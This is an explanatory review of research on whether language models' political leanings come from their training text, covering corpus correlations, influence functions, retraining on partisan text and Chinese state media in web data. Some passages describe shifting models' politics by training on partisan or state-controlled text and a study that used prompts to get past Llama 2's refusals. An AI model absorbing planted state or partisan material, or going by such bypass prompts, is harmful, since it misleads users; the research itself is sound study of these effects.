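A policy stance is also more than an association between words. An article in favour of the death penalty and an article against it will both contain "murder", "execution" and "justice", so counting neighbouring words does little to distinguish them. To acquire a stance from text, a model has to learn what writers claim about an issue and which claims are more common. One of Ceron and colleagues' research questions was whether the close link between text and model that earlier researchers had found for gender and race would hold for political stances.

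The remaining argument is a practical one, that the remedy depends on the cause. A company can replace its judges or rewrite a rule fairly quickly, but changing the corpus means repeating pretraining. If part of the lean follows from accuracy, the company might leave that part alone. A developer can reduce the visible slant without knowing its origin by telling the model to be neutral. But that instruction works only where it is included, and other businesses build products on the same model with their own prompts. However, the need to know the cause is not evidence that it lies in the corpus.

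Xu and colleagues borrow a comparison from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who likens the selection of training data to the making of a religious canon, in which a few authorities decided what later generations would read. They want developers to document their sources, filters and known biases, and lawmakers to require independent audits. Ceron and colleagues also ask for documentation, but do not call for equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text.

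US government purchasing rules also give a reason to ask about causes. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on the language models that US agencies buy. It requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and says developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The cause matters because a company that wrote a partisan rule would violate this condition, while one whose model had absorbed a lean from the web arguably would not. In December 2025 a memo from the White House budget director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It allows them to ask vendors about pretraining, post-training and bias tests,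 but includes no way to tell an intended lean from an inherited one. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A coalition that included EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, arguing that "ideological neutrality" had no definition and that officials could use it to put political pressure on developers. The agency dropped most of that language from the final clause but kept the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content", as Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing the order's principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

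### What outsiders can inspect

Researchers could not test any of these arguments while companies kept their training text secret. That began to change when research groups published corpora of the kind companies use. Google researchers made C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, combines web pages with books, academic papers and code. RedPajama began as an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, and the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma for its own OLMo models.

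OLMo matters most for this question because the institute released the models together with their training data. Most other models that researchers have paired with a corpus were trained on somewhat different data. Xu and colleagues studied eight chat models, and only the two OLMo models had trained on the exact corpus the researchers searched. For Llama 3 they used RedPajama as a stand-in, and for two older models they used corpora that differed from the real training data through filtering or additions. If a model's answers don't match an approximate corpus, the reason may be that the model trained on different data.

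Researchers can learn little from a corpus of several terabytes unless they can search it. In 2024 Yanai Elazar and colleagues presented What's In My Big Data?, a set of tools for counting and searching text in very large corpora. A researcher can enter a phrase such as "lethal injection" and retrieve documents that contain it. Xu and colleagues, including Elazar, used this to find text about Supreme Court cases. Keyword search misses documents that discuss the issue in other words. Ceron and colleagues instead drew random samples, which show how common political text is but may contain few documents on any one dispute.

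The most widely used chatbots remain closed. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed so little about the data behind GPT-4 and Claude that outsiders did not even know the size of the corpus. Post-training is even harder to examine. Of the three model families Ceron and colleagues chose, only Olmo 3 came with both its pretraining and post-training data. The models they tested have between 7 billion and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. What these studies establish about the origin of a political lean therefore applies to ChatGPT or Claude only by analogy.

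### Correlation

The easiest way to use an open corpus is to compare its political leaning with that of a model trained on it. Researchers collect political documents from the corpus, have a language model label the stance of each, and average the labels for each issue. They then ask the trained model about the same issues and calculate the correlation between its answers and the corpus averages.

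This method has an advantage over experiments because it examines the text the model actually learned from. It can also provide evidence against a theory. If a corpus contained mostly opposition to gun control but the model's answers firmly supported it, the balance of stances in the corpus could not explain those answers.

A high correlation between a model's positions and those in its corpus is limited evidence that the corpus caused the model's bias. One reason is that similar people may have written the corpus and the example dialogues. Another is that correlation measures whether the model leans most where the corpus leans most, not how far it leans. Suppose the documents on three issues take the left-wing position 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the model takes it 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the model is 20 points further left than its corpus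 on every issue. Post-training could have added all 20 points without lowering the correlation.

The number of issues also affects how high a correlation must be to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Ceron and colleagues studied eight policy areas, so a correlation across them has to exceed about 0.71. For the 32 court cases that Xu and colleagues used, the threshold is about 0.35. These thresholds treat the issues as independent, but opinions on issues such as welfare and migration tend to go together, so the evidence is probably weaker than the number of issues suggests.

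### Retraining

Only an experiment that changes what a model is trained on can show that text changes the political leaning of its answers. A fair test gives one model further training on partisan text and another, the control, the same amount of politically neutral text, because any further training can alter a model's answers.

Continued pretraining is affordable, but it cannot show where a model's existing lean came from. It also differs from ordinary pretraining in that the new text comes last and is concentrated, whereas political documents in an ordinary corpus are scattered among text on other subjects. Xu and colleagues said they studied correlations because research had neglected the original pretraining and repeating it would be expensive.

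### The influence of single documents

Researchers use training data attribution to try to identify the documents that influenced a particular answer. In principle, they could measure a document's influence by training the model once with it and once without it, then comparing the two answers. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a billion would require a billion extra training runs, so researchers estimate the difference instead.

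The best-known estimate is the influence function, which approximates how an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

**influence of a document = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L**

Here φ is the behaviour being measured, such as the probability that the model answers "abolish the death penalty". The term ∇φ is how much φ would change with a small increase in each of the model's internal numbers. L is the model's error in predicting the document's text, and −∇L is the direction in which training on the document pushes those numbers. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the error over all the training data, because changing some numbers harms the model's other predictions more than changing others.

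An invented model with two internal numbers shows how the estimate works without that correction. Training on a newspaper column raises the first number by 3 and lowers the second by 1. The probability of the "abolish" answer rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and by 4 for each unit of the second. The column's influence is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2, so training on it makes the answer slightly more likely. A real model has billions of such numbers, and a researcher would repeat the calculation for every document.

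Computing time is one obstacle. In a test by Kowal and colleagues, influence functions took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples. At that speed, scoring the 9.7 billion web documents left in the Olmo 3 collection after duplicates were removed would take more than 350 years, although using many machines at once would shorten this.

The results can also be superficial. Kowal and colleagues describe several studies in which attribution methods mostly returned texts worded like the question. An ordinary keyword-ranking formula matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the source of a fact. Matching on wording might be tolerable for a date or a name, but it is a serious fault for a political stance. A question about abortion would bring up pages containing the word "abortion", even though the model's answer may depend more on thousands of pages about personal freedom, medicine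 or religion.

Their own method replaces the single answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a general trait. They tested it on two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, that had been further trained on data that made them behave badly. Removing the highest-scoring training examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour. Something similar might work for a political lean, but the traits they tested were "evil" and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and the examples came from small post-training datasets.

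Different methods also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models, and each method scored the same 1,000 training documents for a given model. The methods fell into four families, which use the gradients in the formula above, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate program, or shared words.

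Methods from different families agreed little about which documents mattered. The full rankings from gradient-based methods had a negligible correlation with those from methods that compare meaning. The researchers then tried the easier task of using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy consistently exceeded 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on similar meaning. Even within the gradient family, adding the H⁻¹ correction changed the overall ranking almost completely, although the corrected and uncorrected methods still agreed fairly well on pairs of documents.

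Disagreement between the methods does not show which one is right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not set out to judge that. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the documents came from further training on tasks such as mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, not from pretraining on political text. But they warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data, and this concern applies especially to politics. A critic could blame a chatbot's answer on one newspaper while a defender used another method to blame it on something else, and both could present a ranked list as proof.

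Even a reliable method might not find a single document responsible for a political lean. If the lean reflects the balance of millions of documents, each one contributes almost nothing, so it is more useful to estimate the combined influence of a group, such as all the news articles or all the posts from one forum. The most direct way to check such an estimate is to change that part of the training text and train the model again.

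## Does training on partisan text change a model's politics?

Further training on partisan text changes a model's political answers, sometimes only slightly and sometimes enough to move the model to the other side of the political spectrum. Most of the evidence comes from continued pretraining, in which researchers can ask a model the same political questions before and after it trains on the chosen texts.

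Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on partisan text. Both models date from 2019 and have fewer than 2 billion parameters. They also investigated where existing models' politics come from, and tested whether a model's politics affect practical work such as detecting hate speech.

### Placing older models on the compass

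Before changing any model, Feng and colleagues used the 62 statements of the Political Compass to measure the politics of 14 models, from Google's BERT (2018) to GPT-4. Small, old models perform poorly on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers inferred agreement with the statements in two other ways.

BERT and related models, including RoBERTa, learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers gave them a statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten most likely words for the gap. They added up the probabilities of approving words, such as "agree" and "endorse", and subtracted those of disapproving words, such as "disagree" and "oppose". A difference above 0.3 counted as strong agreement. For example, if the approving words totalled 0.55 and the disapproving ones 0.15, the difference would be 0.40, which is strong agreement.

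Models that continue text, such as GPT-2, wrote a reply to each statement, and a separate program checked whether the reply agreed with it. The researchers repeated this ten times and dropped replies that the program labeled with low confidence. People checked a sample of 110 replies and found that the program had correctly labeled about 97% of those with a clear stance.

The models fell in all four quarters of the political compass. They differed more on social questions (an average of about 3 points from the centre) than on economic ones (about 0.9). BERT and its relatives were generally more authoritarian than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that the books used in training may be the reason. Much of the early models' training text came from a collection called BookCorpus, while later models learned mostly from web pages, and modern web text tends to be more liberal than older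 books.

That explanation is plausible but untested. Feng and colleagues offer a rival one, that OpenAI's use of human feedback to train GPT-3's later versions and their successors may have made them more liberal. This can't explain GPT-2's position, because GPT-2 had no such training. The difference between BERT and GPT-2 could also come partly from the measurements, since the researchers judged BERT's politics by how it filled in a single missing word and GPT-2's by whole replies. If a model tends to fill the gap with "agree" whatever the statement, its score depends on how the political compass statements are worded.

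### Training on six partisan corpora

Feng and colleagues assembled six corpora of similar size. Three contained news articles from outlets that AllSides, a media-rating company, places on the left, in the centre or on the right. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums, with the non-political forums serving as the centre. A program removed text that looked like hate speech, so the partisan corpora contained more ordinary argument and reporting than extremist material. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each model on each corpus.

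Left-leaning text generally moved the models toward the left and libertarian side, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The largest change, much larger than most, was in RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Its social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the scale from −10 to 10, or from moderately authoritarian to moderately libertarian.

| Text added to RoBERTa | Average change on the social scale | Average change on the economic scale |
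|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suspect that training on Reddit text moved the social score more because Reddit users argue mostly about cultural issues, while news outlets report more on the economy.

These average shifts are small for the compass. When Röttger and colleagues changed one verb in their prompt, GPT-3.5's economic score moved by 1.7 points and its social score by 2.5. The two studies used different models and methods, but the comparison suggests that the size of a typical shift in the 2023 experiment means little. The direction of the shifts is better evidence, because left-leaning and right-leaning text usually moved the same model in opposite directions.

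Feng and colleagues thought the shifts might be small because they had added too little text or trained on it too briefly, so they trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes. The model still came nowhere near the ends of the scale, and its economic score stayed close to the centre. More training on the same kind of text is evidently not enough to produce an extremely partisan model, although Feng and colleagues do not rule out that someone could make one by other means.

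Feng and colleagues also divided the corpora at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office, and trained on the earlier and later text separately. In most cases the later text left the model further from the centre. Some results were odd. For example, RoBERTa was further left on economic questions after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones. They suggest that the model had picked up anti-establishment feeling among right-wing users, but the shifts are so small that they could also be due to chance.

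### Effects on detecting hate speech and misinformation

A change in compass scores might matter little if it didn't affect other tasks, so the researchers trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan copies to detect hate speech and false political statements. They used the same labelled examples for all five, so any difference between the copies had to come from the partisan text or from chance.

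Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly changed. On misinformation, the original scored 88.8%, the copy trained on left-leaning news 88.6%, and the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts 86.0%. Scores also differed depending on which group the hate speech targeted. The table gives each copy's score out of 100.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
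|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The copies trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report that the copies trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people, but the evidence is weaker. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score on hate speech against men, and the differences for white people were mostly about a point or less.

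The misinformation results followed party lines more closely. Copies trained on left-leaning text were stricter with falsehoods from right-wing outlets and more lenient with those from left-wing ones, and copies trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. For example, the original RoBERTa flagged false claims by Donald Trump about record crime and by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. Both copies trained on right-leaning text missed Trump's claim, and both trained on left-leaning text missed Sanders's. The partisan text had therefore changed how the models detected misinformation as well as how they answered political questionnaires.

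### Speeches, encyclopedias and newer models

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, and neither is a chatbot. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) tried to shift the politics of a chat model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They collected about 87,000 speeches from European Parliament debates between 2009 and 2023. They trained five copies of the model, each on the speeches of one political group, and tested them on 22 statements from EUandI, a voting advice application for the 2019 European election.

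The unaltered model refused to give an opinion on any of the statements. The researchers found three prompts that got past the refusals and combined the results. After training, the copies moved substantially toward their groups' positions, but some matched those positions more closely than others. The copies trained on speeches by the Greens, the Left and the far-right Identity and Democracy group each had recognisable politics. The copy trained on speeches by the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) did not, although the EPP supplied 25,455 speeches and the Greens only 6,398.

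Chalkidis and Brandl think the reason is that the EPP is a broad alliance whose members disagree with one another. Its positions are also hard to infer from text. When the researchers read German parties' written reasons and guessed the parties' answers, they were right 90% of the time for the Greens but only 75% for the Christian Democrats, an EPP member. If this explanation is correct, the consistency of the views in a corpus may matter more than its size. The copies' explanations sometimes supported the opposite of the option they had chosen, so the researchers had to read the explanations and relabel the answers by hand.

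Chalkidis and Brandl turned each speech into an answer to a question that began "What is your opinion on" and named the topic of the debate. The training data therefore resembled the example dialogues used in post-training more than the text used in ordinary continued pretraining. This format trained the model to answer requests for an opinion as a party's politicians would, and did so more directly than including their speeches among other texts would have.

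In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on political articles from Wikipedia and another on matched articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. They had the original model and both copies debate users with assigned political views, and recorded how often each model adopted the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right.

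The Wikipedia copy had further training on the same subjects and kept its leftward pattern, so the reversal in the other copy can't be a side effect of training on encyclopedia articles about politics. The result also shows how a political lean could spread when one company trains a model on text from another's, as happened with Qwen.

### Chinese state media in training text

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues connected such an experiment to text already in training data. They asked whether governments that control their national media also influence language models by changing the web text that models learn from. Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT with and without state media, so the researchers ran six smaller studies, most of them about China. In a Good Authority article, *State media control impacts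 the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they acknowledge that no single study could prove the claim.

The first study looked for state media in CulturaX, an open dataset of web pages in many languages. The researchers compared its 189.5 million Chinese documents with scripted news articles, whose text the Chinese state supplies to newspapers, and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app.

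A page on the paper's companion website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes the matching. Software split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and compared them with those in the state articles. The similarity score is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. A score of 0.2 counted as a match, so two documents with 100 different sequences each would have to share 20.

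By this test, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state media. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. It peaked at about 24% among those that used terms connected with the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven, because they counted state phrasing wherever it appeared but counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would remove only a small part of the material. The matching detects shared wording, not approval, so some of the other pages may quote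 official language to criticise it.

### Whether commercial models have seen it

CulturaX is open, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude could have filtered state media out of their own data. In the second study, the researchers therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and recorded whether they supplied the rest. The models did so 3% to 10% of the time, and they completed phrases from general Chinese web text as often or less often.

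This is good evidence that the companies' training text contained state media, though the test is fairly lenient. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion site, explains that a completion counted if changing less than 40% of its characters would produce the expected ending. Official Chinese is also formulaic, so a model may more easily complete its phrases without having been trained on them.

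The researchers later reran the test on models from 2026 and found much higher rates. An increase is unsurprising because larger models generally memorise more. Its size is uncertain because the researchers explicitly told the new models to continue the text and let them write four times as much, which gave more chances for a match.

A model can also reproduce a phrase without reflecting its politics in other answers. It might complete a slogan about the party's achievements word for word and still describe China as a dictatorship when a user asks. The third study addressed this difference.

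### Two comparison corpora

Waight and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 additional pretraining on scripted news articles. They asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a version without the additional pretraining. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in almost 80% of the comparisons.

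The 80% figure is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's, not the share of its answers that supported the government. If the training had changed nothing, the figure would be about 50%. Either a slightly more favourable tone on most questions or a complete reversal on most of them could produce 80%. At least one answer did reverse, with the model calling China an autocratic country before the training and a democratic one afterwards.

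To test whether the scripts themselves made Llama 2's answers more favourable to China, the researchers repeated the training with two other corpora. One was unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, and the other was general Chinese web text from CulturaX. Llama 2 is essentially an English-language model, so any large addition of Chinese text might have had the same effect, as might the ordinary style and subject matter of Chinese news.

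*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three corpora made the answers more favourable, in amounts of up to 64,000 documents. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general web text. Since even general web text had an effect, some of the shift to almost 80% would have happened with any Chinese text, but the larger effect of scripted news means that the scripts also contributed to it.

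State control has also influenced the general web text used for comparison. If that text matches CulturaX as a whole, about 105 of every 6,400 documents resemble state media. People who write online under censorship also leave out criticism they might otherwise publish. Comparing scripted news with this corpus therefore probably understates the full effect of state control.

The training also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese, because the model represents some of their text with the same tokens. A government's domestic press could therefore influence a model's answers to people who never read it.

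### The same question in two languages

The experiment suggested that if commercial models had learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies tested this prediction by asking one model the same questions in both languages. One advantage of this design is that the company, the model and most of its rules stay the same.

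In a blinded comparison of answers from GPT-3.5, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their choices were no different from chance, which rules out GPT-3.5 simply being more complimentary in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked chatbots and with questions about Russia and North Korea. The gap was wider in larger models.

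The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, so those results came from models that their makers have since retired. Solomon Messing, one of its authors, reports that every current model the team tested in 2026 still answers more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, and its English answers included official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". Government regulation and company policy are obvious alternative explanations for the answers of a Chinese company's model, and comparing two languages does not rule them out.

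The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. According to the companion site's *Cross-National Audit*, each model answered about 135 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in both English and the national language. Other language models then judged which answer reflected better on the government, and the researchers compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

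Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. The language made little difference where the press was free, and in some of those countries the English answer was slightly more favourable. In the 2026 rerun, which covered 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people put online. A model trained on little text in a language might give vaguer answers in it, and a judge could mistake vagueness for approval. Refusals also make the newer figures harder to interpret. The rerun left out any question that a model declined to answer in either language, which removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only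 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

UC San Diego reports that the researchers found no evidence that companies set out to please governments or that governments had chatbots in mind when they controlled the press. But the researchers expect some governments to try to influence chatbots this way now that the effect is known.

### State media in other languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media appears in text in other languages. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora, for pages from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. It includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls, labelled separately.

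| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media's share is highest in languages with little other text online. Russian and Chinese have far more state media pages than Uyghur, but they have so much other material that state media makes up only 1.0% of the Russian total and 0.2% of the Chinese total. In Māori, all the state media comes from independent broadcasters, so a high share does not by itself mean exposure to propaganda.

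The label "controlled" also doesn't identify whose views a page carries. Since 2025 it has applied to the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, which opposes the Chinese government's account of many events. A language could therefore have a high share of controlled media whose outlets contradict each other.

Li and colleagues got the 0.2% figure for Chinese by counting pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues got 1.64% by counting state phrasing on any site. About 12% of Waight's matches were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The two teams used different corpora and lists of sites, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it fits the view that most state text reaches training data through copies.

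In English, controlled and independent state media together have never exceeded about 0.6% of pages in these crawls, and by 2025 they made up 0.19%. Controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise after 2024 came mainly from a drop in pages from independent publishers, many of which had begun to block the programs that collect web pages for training. Publishers that try to protect their journalism from AI companies can therefore change the political mix of the text that remains. The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year, so the rise comes from changes in the number of pages, not from reclassified outlets. With labels from 2022, the share rises similarly, from 33% to 82%.

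Li and colleagues gave articles to already trained models that were answering questions about disputed territories, rather than training a model on this text. Articles from state media moved the answers toward the claims of the country that published them. The researchers' figures show how much material is available to influence a model during training, but the evidence that such material does influence models still comes from experiments like the one on Llama 2.

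### From moving a model to explaining its lean

None of these experiments shows where a model's existing lean came from. Training moved RoBERTa from authoritarian to libertarian and Qwen3-8B from left to right, but both would presumably have moved whatever the origin of their starting positions. Chalkidis and Brandl moved a chat model by training it on questions and answers. If changing a model's lean with one kind of training proved that the same kind had caused the original lean, their result would be as strong evidence that post-training was the cause as the other results are that the corpus was.

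One reason for caution is that the partisan text comes last in training, and Waight's team warns in the Good Authority article that the latest text tends to influence a model most. Feng and colleagues tested models that had no post-training, so their experiment cannot show whether the shifts would persist after it.

The Llama 2 experiment also used far less state media than a real corpus contains, in a far more concentrated form. All of its 6,400 documents were scripted news, while such text makes up at most 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, although that amounts to 3.1 million documents. It is unknown whether the total or the concentration matters more. Feng and colleagues' attempt to make RoBERTa politically extreme suggests that adding more text has a diminishing effect, but RoBERTa is a poor guide to a model trained on trillions of words.

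Partisan text might influence a larger model either more or less than a smaller one. A larger model has usually been trained on more text, so a given set of documents makes up a smaller share of its training data, but it also memorizes more of that data. Waight and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and English answers widened with model size, which suggests that larger models are not less influenced by state media. However, they compared finished commercial models, which differ in many ways besides size. The largest model that any of these researchers retrained had 13 billion parameters. It had previously been trained on very little Chinese, which may have made it unusually easy to influence in that language.

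The *Nature* paper still gives stronger evidence about an original corpus than a retraining experiment alone could. The researchers found the text in training data, showed that commercial models had memorized it and that it could change answers, and then found the expected difference between languages. A company rule that applied equally in every language would not produce that difference. But post-training might, because developers often have fewer examples and judges in languages other than English, and models can also acquire national preferences at that stage.

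The case also concerns favour toward governments, which is separate from left and right. Researchers could trace Chinese state media from newspapers to web pages to a model's answers because it has an identifiable source and distinctive phrases. The left-leaning text on the English-language web has no single author or script, so to connect it with a chatbot's answers, researchers have to compare the stances in a corpus with the model's stances, one issue at a time.

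## Do models agree more with their training text than with the public?

Xu and colleagues measured how strongly eight chat models, the text in five open corpora and a sample of Americans supported the US Supreme Court's ruling in each of 32 cases. Most of the models tended to support the same rulings as the text in the corpora, but few clearly matched the public. The match with the corpora is the more reliable finding, because the mismatch with the public depends heavily on how the researchers scored the answers.

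### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

The opinion data come from *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022), which examined whether the Supreme Court had moved away from public opinion. The Court's rulings were close to the average American's views in 2010 and 2020, but close to the average Republican's in 2021. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,500 adults in April 2010, 2,000 in April 2020 and 2,158 in April 2021. Each survey covered 10 to 12 prominent cases, which the researchers chose from press coverage and, in 2021, with the help of the *New York Times*'s Supreme Court reporter. The questions were about the policy at stake because legal doctrine would have meant little to most respondents.

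In one case, the Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn challenged the New York governor's limits on worship during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents chose between a statement that states cannot prohibit in-person religious gatherings, because of the constitutional right to free exercise of religion, and a statement that they can. The Court sided with the diocese, as did 53.6% of respondents, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. Both party figures include people who only lean toward the party.

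Xu and colleagues put the 32 questions to GPT-4o, Google's Gemma, two sizes of Llama 3, two versions of OLMo, and two older models, T0 and BLOOMZ, from the BigScience research project. They wrote each question in three forms, which required the model to reply with a letter, repeat one of the options, or state whether it preferred one option to the other. They gave the options in both orders, making six prompts per case, and collected five answers to each prompt, for a total of 30. If 12 of a model's 30 answers favoured the diocese, the model would count as 40% in favour of the ruling.

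To get a similar figure for a corpus, they searched it for words linked to each case. For a case on lethal injection, the search terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties, Baze and Rees. They kept documents of up to about 4,000 words. Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two Llama models, rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly for it) or marked it as unrelated. The search retrieved about 14,800 documents within that limit from Dolma. The number per case ranged from 57 for the case on police entering private property without a warrant to 2,005 for the case on protecting immigrants who had arrived as children.

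The researchers then turned the average rating, S, into a share of support. On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues convert an average of 4 into 75%, which fits this rule:

**share of support = (S − 1) / 4**

The corpus score means something slightly different from a survey percentage. A corpus scores 50% on a case if every document is neutral, or if half are strongly in favour and half strongly against. In the survey, 50% would mean an even split.

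The table applies this rule to Dolma's published ratings on six of the cases.

| What the Court ruled | Public | Democrats | Republicans | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States cannot ban religious gatherings in a pandemic | 54% | 29% | 77% | 64% |
| Employers cannot fire people for being gay | 83% | 90% | 75% | 94% |
| Cities cannot ban handguns | 71% | 57% | 93% | 87% |
| Lethal injection is constitutional | 79% | 71% | 93% | 31% |
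| Schools cannot use race in admissions to increase diversity | 85% | 75% | 98% | 43% |
| State prosecutors can obtain President Trump's tax records | 61% | 86% | 28% | 13% |

On lethal injection, the documents in Dolma expressed far more opposition to the ruling than even Democrats did. On religious gatherings, the documents were more conservative than the public as a whole. The figures in the last row are strange because they suggest that web text was more opposed than Republicans to letting prosecutors see Trump's tax records.

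### What a correlation measures

Xu and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation instead of the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues had used:

**r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]**

x is the model's support for the ruling in one case, and y is the support of the corpus or group of people being compared with the model. x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y over all cases, and Σ means summing over all cases. The correlation is 1 if the points (x, y) lie on a straight upward line, −1 if they lie on a straight downward line, and 0 if x and y have no linear relationship.

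The formula uses only distances from each side's own average, so it ignores any constant gap between the two. An invented example with four questions shows the effect. The percentages show support for the left-wing answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Correlation with public | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | | |
| Model X | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 1 | 20 points |
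| Model Y | 5% | 35% | 65% | 95% | 1 | 20 points |
| Model Z | 55% | 45% | 45% | 55% | 0 | 10 points |

The public's percentages average 50% and differ from that average by −15, −5, 5 and 15 points. Model X's percentages average 70% and differ from that average by the same amounts. The products of the paired differences add up to 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500, and so do the squares in each set, so the correlation is 500 / 500 = 1, even though Model X is 20 points to the left of the public on every question.

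Model Y's answers reflect the public's priorities but exaggerate them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) starts from the idea that models' answers may be "directionally correct, but simply uncalibrated", and uses survey data to correct them. Model Z's answers are the closest to the public's in percentage points but have no correlation with them. The alignment score would rank Model Z first, with 0.90, and the other two would score 0.80.

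A weak correlation with the public therefore doesn't show that a model has a political lean, because a model with no overall lean can still be completely uncorrelated with the public. A model that leans heavily can also correlate perfectly.

The study's scale complicates this, because Xu and colleagues recorded support for the Court's rulings rather than for the liberal side. They labelled at least ten of the rulings liberal and most of the others conservative. Suppose that in the invented example the Court had taken the conservative side on questions 2 and 4, and all the answers stayed the same. The public's support for the four rulings would be 35%, 55%, 55% and 35%, and Model X's would be 55%, 35%, 75% and 15%. The correlation would fall from 1 to 0.45.

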